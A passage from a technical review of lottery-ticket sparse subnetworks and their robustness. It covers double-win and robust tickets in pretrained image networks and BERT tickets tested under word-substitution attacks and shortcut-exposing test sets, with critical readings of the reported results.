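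Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better masks because they did not change how the weights are reset. But they reset the weights to their values after one epoch, not to their random starting values. If that epoch already used the calibration objective, the reset weights differed too. They also did not report how much the calibrated and ordinary masks overlap, so the account of large weights and overconfidence remains a hypothesis. Later work supports part of the motivation. *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* reports that sparse training worsens networks' overconfidence, and *Distributionally Robust Ensemble of Lottery Tickets Towards Calibrated Sparse Network Training* tries to correct it by combining several tickets.

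### Double-win tickets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, ask for a mask that transfers to a new task whether or not the new training includes attacks. The procedure starts from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet:

1. Run iterative magnitude pruning on ImageNet, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round and resetting the rest to their pretrained values.
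2. Take the mask with the pretrained weights to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN.
3. Train one copy on ordinary images and another on attacked images, with the usual limit of 8/255.

A subnetwork is a double-win ticket if it matches the dense pretrained network in clean accuracy after ordinary training, and in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack after adversarial training. Its starting weights come from a full ImageNet training run, so it meets a looser definition of a ticket than Frankle and Carbin's.

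Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of pretraining: standard, fast adversarial (one-step attacks) and adversarial (several-step attacks). The table shows the highest sparsity at which a double-win ticket exists.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.26% | 73.79% | 0% |
| Fast adversarial | 89.26% | 79.03% | 79.03% |
| Adversarial | 91.41% | 83.22% | 96.48% |
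| Adversarial, with a random mask | 20% | 0% | – |

(For fast adversarial pretraining, the paper also gives 20% as the lowest figure in one place.)

A random mask fails here, which the product-review results did not show. The choice of weights matters because they already hold what the network learned from ImageNet. The differences between kinds of pretraining are smaller than they look. Adversarial pretraining allows one more round of pruning than standard pretraining on CIFAR-10 and two more on CIFAR-100. The difference is large only on SVHN.

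A ticket "matches" the dense network if its accuracy is within one standard deviation of the dense network's over three runs. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and a dense network whose accuracy varies a lot is easier to match. Each ticket is compared only with the dense network that had the same pretraining, so the table alone does not show which tickets are most accurate. Chen and colleagues report separately that the tickets from adversarial pretraining were the most accurate.

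With adversarial pretraining, masks from adversarial retraining on ImageNet reached the same sparsities as masks from ordinary retraining, so adversarial training during the search added nothing. Pruning in a single round, without retraining, fell short by only one round of pruning. This fits Li and colleagues' success with masks from FGSM training, which takes little compute.

The masks depend heavily on the pretrained weights. At 73.79% sparsity, when masks come from two kinds of pretraining, less than 20% of the weights kept by at least one mask are kept by both, compared with about 15% for two random masks of that size. So no single pattern of connections in a ResNet-50 suits these tasks. Each mask suits the weights it came from, and the mask and weights transfer together.

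### Fewer training images

Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer with only 10% or 1% of the new task's training images (5,000 or 500 for CIFAR-10). Tickets from fast adversarial pretraining beat their dense network by at most 0.75 points on clean images and 0.79 points under attack, while tickets from adversarial pretraining beat theirs by up to 22.53 points on clean images and 8.97 points under attack.

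Pruning can hardly have taught the network anything new, so a gain of 22 points probably means that the dense network did very badly in that setting. Adversarial training overfits easily, and a ResNet-50 with over 20 million weights can memorize attacks on a few hundred images. The comparison between the two kinds of adversarial pretraining fits this reading. At middle sparsities, tickets from the *weaker*, one-step kind did better when data were scarce, by up to these margins:

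| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.97 points | 8.36 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.42 points | 0.70 points |
| SVHN | 10.05 points | 18.49 points |

At higher sparsities, the stronger kind of adversarial pretraining performed best. Chen and colleagues suggest that fast adversarial pretraining leads to a flatter minimum, and they support this with plots of the loss around the trained weights. The plots cover one dataset at one sparsity, so they are more an illustration of the idea than a test of it. On SVHN with little data, the advantage over standard pretraining disappeared at 83.22% sparsity for the fast kind and 97.19% for the stronger kind.

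Chen and colleagues measured accuracy under attack with 20-step PGD and did not report AutoAttack. To check that the sparse networks were not merely hiding their gradients, they also computed attacks on a different robust network and applied them to tickets trained on CIFAR-10:

| Sparsity | Attack computed on the network itself | Attack computed on another network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
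| 0% | 47.11% | 55.54% | 8.4 |
| 89.26% | 56.00% | 62.79% | 6.8 |
| 93.13% | 60.05% | 60.09% | 0.0 |
| 95.60% | 50.85% | 56.49% | 5.6 |

An attack crafted on the network itself should do more damage than one transferred from another network. At 93.13% sparsity it doesn't, so either the direct attack failed there or the figure is a misprint. Under the transferred attack, the sparse networks are still more accurate than the dense one, by 7.3 points at 89.26% sparsity and 1.0 at 95.60%. Accuracy under attack stays above the dense network's throughout, but there are no double-win tickets on CIFAR-10 beyond 91.41% sparsity. The sparser tickets must therefore be failing on clean accuracy.

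### When adversarial pretraining helps

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, test whether adversarial pretraining also helps when nobody will attack the network on the new task. They compare tickets from adversarially pretrained networks, which they call robust, with tickets from ordinarily pretrained ones, which they call natural. (These robust tickets differ from robust scratch tickets, whose weights stay random.) The networks are a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the main measure is clean accuracy on the new task.

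With one round of magnitude pruning and full retraining, robust tickets led on CIFAR-100 by 1.95 points for the ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity and by 2.38 for the ResNet-18 at 99%. The ResNet-50's lead on CIFAR-100 grew to more than 11.75 points, at up to 92% sparsity, when Fu and colleagues froze the ticket and trained only a new final layer. Freezing comes closer to testing a fixed ticket, because the features have to work on the new images unchanged. *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) found that pruning a pretrained network on any one of ten tasks, without retraining its weights, preserved accuracy on the other nine. Brief fine-tuning on the task used for pruning never reduced that accuracy. Broad pretraining probably explains much of the result in both cases.

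To find out when robust tickets perform better, Fu and colleagues froze highly sparse ResNet-18 tickets and tested them on 12 tasks. They measured how far each task's images were from ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images.

| Task | FID from ImageNet | Better ticket |
|---|---|---|
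| CIFAR-10, Aircraft, CIFAR-100, Pets, Flowers, Cars | 151 to 205 | robust, in all six |
| Food | 116 | tie |
| Textures (DTD) | 97 | natural |
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 93 | tie |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 68 | natural |
| Caltech-101 | 57 | robust |
| Caltech-256 | 28 | tie |

Robust tickets won seven tasks, tied three and lost two. Caltech-101 is an exception to the claim that they tie or lose only where the gap between the source and target data is small. Still, the seven wins include all six tasks with the largest gaps, which would have a probability of about 1 in 130 if the gap made no difference.

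The rule may be partly about narrow tasks rather than unfamiliar ones. A dataset with only one kind of subject has a narrow spread of features, which raises its FID even when the subject is familiar. The Pets dataset, for example, counts as distant even though ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. Fu and colleagues also chose the best strength of adversarial pretraining for each task, a selection step that the natural tickets did not have.

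Robust tickets also lost their advantage above 95% sparsity when Fu and colleagues pruned the ResNet-50 over repeated rounds for CIFAR-100. They conjecture that too few pretrained weights survive at that point to preserve much of the robust pretraining, while natural tickets still benefit from a pretrained network that was more accurate on ImageNet. The advantage also shrank when they removed larger blocks of weights, such as whole channels.

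Fu and colleagues say that robust tickets are consistently better on clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and detection of unfamiliar images, but their detailed results only partly support this. The table shows results at the lowest and highest sparsities they list. Detection is measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network, sparsity | Clean accuracy, robust / natural | Under attack, robust / natural | Detection, robust / natural |
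|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20% | 96.30% / 95.79% | 55.83% / 27.89% | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, 89.26% | 95.31% / 94.74% | 47.69% / 19.90% | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 97.60% / 96.66% | 67.40% / 42.66% | 0.80 / 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, 89.26% | 95.72% / 95.77% | 55.32% / 30.79% | 0.78 / 0.76 |

For the ResNet-18, robust tickets were worse at detecting unfamiliar images at all four sparsities tested, and the gap widened from 0.06 to 0.14. For the ResNet-50 they were better, but by only 0.02 at the highest sparsity. Robust tickets had a large lead under attack, and the direction of that difference is real. But the attack must have been mild, because natural tickets kept 20% to 43% of their accuracy, while networks without adversarial training normally fall to about zero at the usual perturbation limit.

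## Tickets in pretrained language models

A ticket in a language model usually starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. BERT, the model that most of this research uses, has 110 million weights and learned during pretraining to fill in missing words in a large body of text. To apply it to a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, researchers train it for a few more epochs on labelled examples. A ticket in BERT consists of a mask and the pretrained values of the weights the mask keeps. It wins if it performs as well as the dense BERT after the same few epochs on the task.

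Winning tickets in pretrained language models are easy to find on clean data. Chen and co-authors (2020) found them at sparsities from 40% to 90%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that Prasanna and co-authors (2020) found that even the worst subnetworks of BERT trained well. If nearly any mask performs well on clean data, then clean performance is weak evidence that a mask will handle shifted or adversarial inputs.

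### Attacks that change words

An attack on an image can move every brightness value by a tiny amount. A word has no brightness to adjust, so an attack on text has to replace words or characters and hope that the meaning survives. Three attacks appear in most experiments on BERT tickets:

| Attack | What it changes |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | finds the words that matter most to the label and replaces them with grammatical synonyms until the label changes |
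| BERT-Attack | replaces words with alternatives that BERT itself proposes, so the sentence stays fluent |
| TextBugger | misspells words by altering characters, and also swaps whole words |

For example, an attacker might change "a funny, touching film" to "a comical, touching film". The attack succeeds if the network's label changes from positive to negative. To find a change that works, the attacker queries the network many times and checks how each change affects the output.

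Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that the network labels correctly and the attack fails to flip. If a BERT model has 94.1% clean accuracy and TextFooler flips 87.0% of its correct predictions, its accuracy under attack is 12.2%.

This figure can overstate or understate robustness. As with images, a stronger attack might have succeeded where these heuristic searches failed. The searches can also change the meaning of the text, in which case the network may be right to change its label. For example, "killer" and "murderous" are near-synonyms, but "a killer soundtrack" stops being praise when it becomes "a murderous soundtrack".

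### Test sets built to expose shortcuts

Other tests use new sentences that are not optimized against a particular network. They target spurious features in text, which are similar to the sand in the background of a desert fox photo.

| Training task | Shortcut in the training data | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does the second sentence follow from the first? | shared words suggest that it does | HANS: half of the high-overlap pairs do not follow |
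| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | shared words suggest that they do | PAWS: many high-overlap pairs differ in meaning |
| FEVER: does the evidence support the claim? | the wording of the claim predicts the answer | FEVER-Symmetric: the claim alone no longer helps |

"The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A network that judges entailment by counting shared words will get such a pair wrong.

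HANS is evenly split between two answers, so guessing scores 50%. In the part of PAWS built from QQP, only 28.2% of the pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "different" scores 71.8%. A dense BERT does much worse, scoring 34.7%.

### Compressed BERT on the shortcut tests

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) removed BERT's smallest weights while training the network on the task. They trained every network, dense or sparse, for five epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

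| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, first version | QQP | PAWS, Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 47.2 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 46.6 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 45.4 |

The 20% row is the best evidence in the paper that pruning can reduce robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Accuracy on MNLI rose by 0.2 points while accuracy on HANS fell by 4.3. The dense BERT was only 9.8 points above chance on HANS, so light pruning removed almost half of that margin. The losses on the other two tasks are smaller, and FEVER-Symmetric has only about 700 examples, so a 2-point drop there is about 14 examples.

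Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that let each word draw on other words in the text, had a similar effect. Accuracy on MNLI stayed within 0.2 points of the dense network's in all three versions that Du and colleagues tried, while accuracy on HANS fell by 4 to 6 points.

They also tested small networks with 66 million weights. DistilBERT and MiniLM, which were trained to imitate BERT, scored 51.2% and 51.4% on HANS. Two small BERTs trained without imitation scored 51.6% and 52.2%, and BERT pruned to about the same size scored 54.7%. Most of the drop in score therefore seems to come from having fewer weights, however the smaller network is made, though pruning a large network did the least harm. The studies of corrupted and attacked images also found that a network pruned from a large one beats a small dense one.

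Du and colleagues attribute the loss to shortcuts. They used an existing split of the MNLI test questions into easy ones, which shortcuts can answer, and hard ones. The pruned network was 16.1 points more accurate on the easy questions at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points more accurate at 85%. They conclude that compressed models overfit the easy examples. However, the network at 85% sparsity had also lost accuracy overall, and a weaker model will usually lose more on hard questions. The comparison starts at 20% sparsity, so it doesn't show how wide the gap was before pruning.

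Their remedy uses the pruned networks to find the easy examples:

1. Prune BERT to five different sparsities.
2. For each training example, compute the variance of the five losses. A low variance marks an easy example.
3. Turn the variance into a difficulty $d$ between a minimum $\alpha$ and 1.
4. Raise each probability that the dense BERT gives to an answer to the power $d$, and rescale so that they sum to 1.
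5. Train the pruned network mostly to match these softened probabilities.

On MNLI, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the dense BERT gives the three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the easiest example, softening changes them to 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, which trains the pruned network to be less confident on that example. At 40% sparsity, softening raised the pruned network's accuracy on HANS from 54.7% to 58.6%, still below the dense BERT's 59.8%. On the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, the pruned network was more accurate than the dense BERT by 3.0 and 1.9 points, although the dense BERT was not trained with softening.

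### Compressed BERT under attack

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, attacked compressed versions of an MNLI BERT with TextFooler.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 84.5% | 8.1% |
| 45% of attention heads removed | 80.9% | 9.1% |
| The same, then trained further | 83.2% | 7.2% |
| The same, trained further to imitate the dense BERT | 84.2% | 8.3% |
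| Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 80.7% | 40.2% |
| The same, then trained further | 82.9% | 7.1% |

Pruning alone slightly raised accuracy under attack, and further training then lowered it. All the pruned versions were within about a point of the dense BERT, which had almost no robustness. Rounding the weights had a far larger effect than pruning, but that effect also disappeared after more training. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as a regularizer and that the extra training makes the network overfit again.

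Xu and colleagues also measured how often a compressed network gives the same label as the dense one. The pruned network that learned by imitation came within 0.3 points of the dense BERT's accuracy but gave a different label on 6.7% of inputs. Kim's image tickets also changed many accept-or-review decisions at matched accuracy. Neither study compared two separately trained dense networks as a control.

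Neither study tested winning tickets, though later papers on BERT tickets cite both as evidence that such tickets lose robustness. Du and colleagues say they used standard pruning without rewinding, and Xu and colleagues removed heads from a network already trained on the task and kept its trained weights.

### A mask learned from attacked text

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, did test clean tickets, and also proposed a way to find robust ones. Like the image methods that search under attack, theirs freezes the weights and learns a mask from attacked examples:

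1. Fine-tune BERT on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight $i$ a parameter $\log\alpha_i$ that controls how likely the weight is to stay.
3. For 20 epochs, draw a random mask, run the masked network on attacked examples, and update the parameters to reduce both the error and the number of weights kept.
4. Rank the weights by $\log\alpha_i$ and delete the lowest, down to whatever sparsity one wants.
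5. Reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune them for three epochs on ordinary text.

The search draws its masks with the Gumbel-sigmoid trick that Zhang and colleagues used to find unbiased subnetworks in vision. The trick turns $\log\alpha_i$, a random number and a temperature $\beta_i$ into a value $s_i$ strictly between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues use a version with one more step, known as the hard concrete distribution:

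$$m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s_i-0.1)\big)$$

This step stretches the range of $s_i$ to [−0.1, 1.1] and clips the result to [0, 1]. A mask entry is therefore exactly 0 when $s_i$ is at most 1/12, exactly 1 when $s_i$ is at least 11/12, and has a useful gradient in between.

The stretch also makes it possible to penalize the number of weights kept. An entry is nonzero when $s_i>1/12$. Solving that inequality for the random number gives

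$$P(m_i\neq0)=\sigma\big(\log\alpha_i+\beta_i\log 11\big)$$

For instance, with $\beta_i=0.5$, a weight with $\log\alpha_i=0$ has a 77% chance of a nonzero mask entry, and one with $\log\alpha_i=-3$ has a 14% chance. The penalty $\mathcal R(m)$ is the average of these probabilities over all weights. The search minimizes the loss on attacked examples plus $\lambda\,\mathcal R(m)$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours smaller networks.

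The attack used during the search shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word fragments inside the network, which have gradients that an attack can follow. The search therefore never includes word replacement, the kind of attack used against the finished ticket. In practice, Zheng and colleagues set no limit on the size of the shift and take two to five steps of a fixed length.

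Step 5 is the most surprising because the final training uses only clean text. Tickets on images had almost no robustness after ordinary training, so their surviving weights needed adversarial training. Here, any robustness gained from the search must come from its choice of which pretrained weights to keep.

### What the robust tickets gained

The table shows accuracy in percent on clean text and then under TextFooler, averaged over five runs. IMDB consists of long film reviews, AG News of news articles sorted by topic, and SST-2 of single sentences from film reviews. FreeLB is adversarial training on perturbed embeddings, and InfoBERT is another method for more robust fine-tuning. Both keep all of BERT's weights.

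| Network | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| Clean ticket | 94.0 / 7.2 | 93.7 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 4.1 |
| Random mask | 93.1 / 7.4 | 94.0 / 6.3 | 83.2 / 2.4 |
| Dense BERT, FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
| Dense BERT, InfoBERT | 95.2 / 32.4 | 94.4 / 25.1 | 92.1 / 18.3 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |
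| Sparsity of the tickets | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The clean tickets were less accurate than the dense BERT under all three attacks on all three datasets. The gap is clear on IMDB, where TextBugger reduced the ticket's accuracy to 16.0% and the dense network's to 25.8%. On SST-2 the gaps are under one percentage point, or fewer than nine of the 872 test sentences. These results are the direct evidence that clean BERT tickets lose robustness at sparsities of 20% to 40%.

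The robust ticket's gain on IMDB was very large. On AG News, the ticket beat the best dense defence by 3.4 points under TextFooler and by 1 point under BERT-Attack (12.1% against 11.1%). On SST-2, it beat InfoBERT by 8.4 points under TextFooler but trailed FreeLB slightly under TextBugger (42.1% against 42.4%). Zheng and colleagues also tested three similar tasks at 30% sparsity. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 7.7% to 18.4% on MNLI, from 4.7% to 17.0% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and from 24.8% to 47.2% on QQP.

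The AG News and QQP tickets are robust tickets in the strict sense, since they were more accurate on both clean and attacked text than the dense BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. The tickets for IMDB, QNLI and MNLI were 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than that model on clean text. The SST-2 ticket was 1.1 points less accurate, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

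### The mask and the starting weights

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Version | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ticket | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Magnitude pruning in place of the learned mask | 15.1% | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| Learned mask without the adversarial loss | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Robust mask, new random weights | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
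| All weights present, those outside the ticket reset at random | 13.4% | 21.8% | 15.7% |
| The same, trained for 10 epochs instead of 3 | 18.6% | 24.6% | 27.5% |

The method needs both the learned mask and the adversarial loss. Magnitude pruning with the adversarial loss produced a ticket barely better than the dense BERT, and a learned mask without that loss was worse than the dense BERT on every dataset.

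The mask gives no benefit without the pretrained weights, even on clean text, where accuracy on IMDB fell to 87.9%. The last two rows show results for a dense network in which only the weights selected by the ticket keep their pretrained values. This network was more robust than an ordinary BERT on all three datasets. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that some pretrained weights make a network easier to attack, and that the ticket works partly by removing their values.

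On SST-2, this full-size network matched the ticket under attack after longer training and was a point more accurate on clean text (91.9% against 90.9%). Sparsity itself therefore contributed nothing on SST-2, but it clearly contributed on IMDB, where the full-size network stayed 37 points behind.

The gains also depend on the amount of pruning. Accuracy under attack first rose with sparsity, then fell, and in heavily pruned networks it dropped to the level of a clean ticket. Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities between 10% and 90%, reported the one with the best robustness for each dataset, and used the same sparsity for the clean ticket and the random mask. Reporting the best of several noisy scores inflates the result a little. This inflation cannot explain the 43-point lead on IMDB, but it could account for a meaningful part of the 3.4-point lead on AG News.

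### Robust tickets in the first epoch

The search takes 20 epochs of adversarial training, against three for ordinary fine-tuning, and deleting scattered weights doesn't speed up ordinary hardware. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) address both problems by removing whole attention heads and neurons and by stopping the search early:

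1. Attach an importance coefficient to every attention head and every neuron in BERT's intermediate layers.
2. Train the weights and coefficients together with FreeLB, adding a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero.
3. Every twentieth of an epoch, note which heads and neurons pruning would keep. Stop when this list has barely changed five times in a row.
4. Delete a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, reset the rest to their pretrained values, and fine-tune them on ordinary text for 10 epochs.

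In Xi and colleagues' search, the list settled after roughly 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. Robust Bird, the early-ticket method for images, also stops searching when its mask settles, but it searches on clean images and then trains on attacked ones. Xi and colleagues search with adversarial training and then train on clean text, so they need adversarial training only for the short search.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler attack from their experiments, in which they trained the dense networks for 10 epochs. Speed is relative to adversarial training of the dense BERT with PGD, and counts the time spent on the search.

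| Network | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8% | 17.9% | 28.6% | 7 to 10 times |
| Clean early ticket | 3.4% | 13.4% | 32.8% | 7 to 19 times |
| Dense BERT, PGD | 30.2% | 18.1% | 36.8% | 1 |
| Dense BERT, FreeLB | 35.0% | 29.4% | 34.8% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Zheng and colleagues' ticket | 58.6% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 0.4 times |
| Robust early ticket | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% | 7 to 14 times |

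The robust early ticket took less time than ordinary fine-tuning of the dense BERT on all three datasets, because the search is short and the network it trains is smaller. Its savings therefore don't come only from a shorter schedule, which was the objection to the faster image tickets of Li and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of the ordinary dense BERT's on IMDB and AG News, and 0.6 points higher on SST-2.

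The clean early ticket is an exception to the pattern of lost robustness. On AG News, it was 1.4 to 4.2 points more accurate than the dense BERT under all three attacks.

### How much of the gain survives a stronger baseline

Xi and colleagues' results weaken the earlier claims for SST-2 and AG News. On SST-2, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the dense BERT for three epochs, and it scored 5.0% under TextFooler. Xi and colleagues trained it for ten epochs, and it scored 17.9% on the same 872 sentences. This increase alone removes more than half of the 21.7-point lead that Zheng and colleagues reported. On AG News, the dense BERT's score rose from 14.9% to 28.6%, though the two papers attacked different samples of articles. On IMDB, the score hardly changed.

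FreeLB also improved with the longer schedule. On SST-2, a dense BERT with adversarial training then beat both kinds of robust ticket under TextFooler, and under BERT-Attack it scored 23.8%, against 22.7% for the early ticket and 20.8% for Zheng and colleagues' ticket. On AG News, Zheng and colleagues' ticket was about level with the dense defences, while the early ticket led them by 4 points under TextFooler but trailed them by 6 under TextBugger. Robust tickets clearly beat adversarial training of the whole network only on IMDB.

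It is also unclear why longer ordinary training should make BERT harder to attack. The network may become so confident that its output hardly changes when a single word does. TextFooler uses those output changes to rank words, so it would struggle to rank them, and the network would look more robust without being so. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before the attack would test this, because it makes the output sensitive to word changes again without changing any label.

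On IMDB, the robust early ticket in Xi and colleagues' experiments had nearly the same accuracy under three attacks, scoring 63.8% under TextFooler, 63.8% under TextBugger and 63.0% under BERT-Attack. Different attacks usually do different amounts of damage, and the dense BERT scored 11.8%, 23.2% and 7.8%. The ticket's similar scores could mean that it classifies a fixed group of reviews correctly however their words are changed. If those reviews were mostly of one class, such as negative, the network might be defaulting to that class whenever the text becomes unfamiliar. Separate accuracies under attack for positive and negative reviews would show whether this happens, but neither paper's main results include them.

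Robustness in these networks also depends on details that hardly affect clean accuracy. Xi and colleagues pruned the IMDB network in four ways, either ranking the units across all layers or taking the same share from every layer:

| Heads | Neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| same share per layer | same share per layer | 91.5% | 1.2% |
| ranked across layers | same share per layer | 91.6% | 35.4% |
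| same share per layer | ranked across layers | 91.4% | 56.0% |
| ranked across layers | ranked across layers | 91.7% | 63.8% |

Across these four tickets, clean accuracy varied by 0.3 points and accuracy under attack varied by more than 60, so choosing among them by clean accuracy would in effect be choosing at random. Layer-by-layer pruning also hurt adversarially trained image networks, though by much less.

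### Subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, searched for sparse BERT networks that resist shortcuts, using the same three tasks as Du and colleagues. Their main tool is a debiasing loss called product of experts. It needs a second, much simpler classifier that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as the share of words that two sentences have in common. If $p_m$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities from the main network and the simple classifier, the loss on an example with correct answer $y$ is

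$$L=-\log\,\text{softmax}\big(\log p_m+\log p_b\big)_y$$

Suppose the simple classifier gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 and the other two answers 0.05 each, while the main network still gives all three equal probability. Ordinary training would give a loss of 1.10 whatever the correct answer. With the combined probabilities, the loss is 0.11 if the correct answer is "follows" and 3.00 otherwise. Learning the shortcut would therefore reduce the main network's loss much less than learning the exceptions.

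Park and colleagues' debiasing method for images also gives more weight to exceptions to the shortcut. Unlike Park and colleagues, Liu and colleagues have to know the shortcut in advance and design features for it.

They used this loss to learn masks in three settings:

| Weights under the mask | Result with the debiasing loss |
|---|---|
| BERT after ordinary fine-tuning, left unchanged | less reliant on shortcuts than the dense BERT, with at least 95% of its ordinary accuracy up to 70% sparsity |
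| Pretrained weights, then fine-tuned alone (a ticket) | generally level with a dense BERT that also trained with the debiasing loss |
| Pretrained weights, never fine-tuned | also level with that dense BERT, up to about 50% sparsity |

The training after the mask search affected a ticket's robustness more than the mask did. A debiased mask followed by ordinary fine-tuning still beat an ordinary dense BERT on the shifted test sets, so the mask provided some resistance to shortcuts. Most tickets did clearly better when fine-tuning also used the debiasing loss.

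Results for two other networks, RoBERTa (BERT with an improved training recipe) and BERT-large (a bigger BERT), show where the gain comes from. In both, the mask is applied to weights already fine-tuned on MNLI in the standard way.

| Network | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, HANS | BERT-large, MNLI | BERT-large, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary training | 87.14% | 68.33% | 86.84% | 69.44% |
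| Dense, debiasing loss | 86.56% | 76.15% | 86.25% | 76.27% |
| 50% sparse mask, debiasing loss | 85.40% | 75.17% | 85.47% | 75.40% |

The sparse networks beat the ordinary dense ones on HANS by 6 to 7 points. Dense networks trained with the debiasing loss outperformed the sparse ones on both HANS and MNLI. Pruning kept most of the benefit of debiasing at half the size, but did not add to it.

Masks still perform poorly at high sparsity. At 90%, a mask over BERT scored 72.1% on MNLI and 52.6% on HANS, which is close to guessing. Increasing the sparsity gradually from 70% to 90% during the search, on Zhu and Gupta's cubic schedule, raised MNLI accuracy to 76.8%.

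### Does ordinary pruning help or hurt on HANS?

Liu and colleagues found that, without debiasing, pruned networks did slightly better than the dense BERT on HANS and PAWS, whereas Du and colleagues found that they did worse. Liu and colleagues note the disagreement and point to the wider range of training and pruning methods in their study, but that doesn't explain why magnitude pruning with an ordinary loss had opposite effects in the two papers.

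The length of training may explain it. Du and colleagues trained every network for five epochs, and they mention that more epochs can improve accuracy on shifted test sets. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the dense BERT on MNLI for three epochs, then pruned it over five more, so the pruned networks' small gain could come from the extra epochs. Chance could also account for a gain of a point or two, since the dense networks in their larger experiments had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.4 points on HANS between runs. The comparison by Du and colleagues is fairer on this question.

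A further complication is that Liu and colleagues based their rule for choosing final networks on results from shifted data. When they learned masks over the fine-tuned BERT, accuracy on MNLI peaked early in the search while resistance to shortcuts kept improving. They therefore considered only networks from the last 30% of the search and picked among those by ordinary accuracy, without using shifted data for the final choice.

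### An upper limit that uses the shifted data

Liu and colleagues also tested how good a mask could be when the search included data without the shortcut. They added the HANS training set to the search and tested on separate HANS examples. Masks over the ordinary fine-tuned BERT reached nearly 100% on these examples at sparsities from 20% to 70%, with accuracy on MNLI close to the dense network's. At 50% sparsity, a ticket with such a mask still scored nearly 90% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, which normally leads a model to learn the shortcut.

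They conclude that a biased BERT contains almost unbiased subnetworks. But as with the similar claim about coloured digits, learning a mask is a form of training, and the search used 30,000 HANS examples. HANS is also synthetic, so its training and test sentences are very similar, and a network can learn to handle them while still relying on shared words elsewhere. The test on a ticket is better evidence than the 100% result because the surviving weights return to their pretrained values and then train only on MNLI, so any lower reliance on the shortcut must come from the mask.

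The same approach narrowed the gap on PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric but did not close it. One version of FEVER-Symmetric had only 708 training examples, and the limit there was not very high.

### From BERT to larger models

Most of these results come from BERT-base, and all concern classification. The largest network, BERT-large, appears only in the experiments on HANS, as does RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues leave text generators such as GPT and T5 to future work. Xi and colleagues say robustness falls sharply when they prune too much, so their tickets are not very sparse.

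The procedures would be hard to repeat on a model with billions of weights. Zheng and colleagues' search alone takes 20 epochs of adversarial training for each task, and many research groups cannot fine-tune a model of that size even once. Xi and colleagues' search ends within the first epoch, so it would be the easiest to scale up.

The comparison would also need different tests. A classifier has a fixed list of answers, so one can count the labels that change when someone rewords the input. A generator's answer can be worded differently and still be correct, or keep almost the same wording and get one fact wrong, so one would have to decide which changes in the output count as errors before measuring whether pruning made the model less robust.
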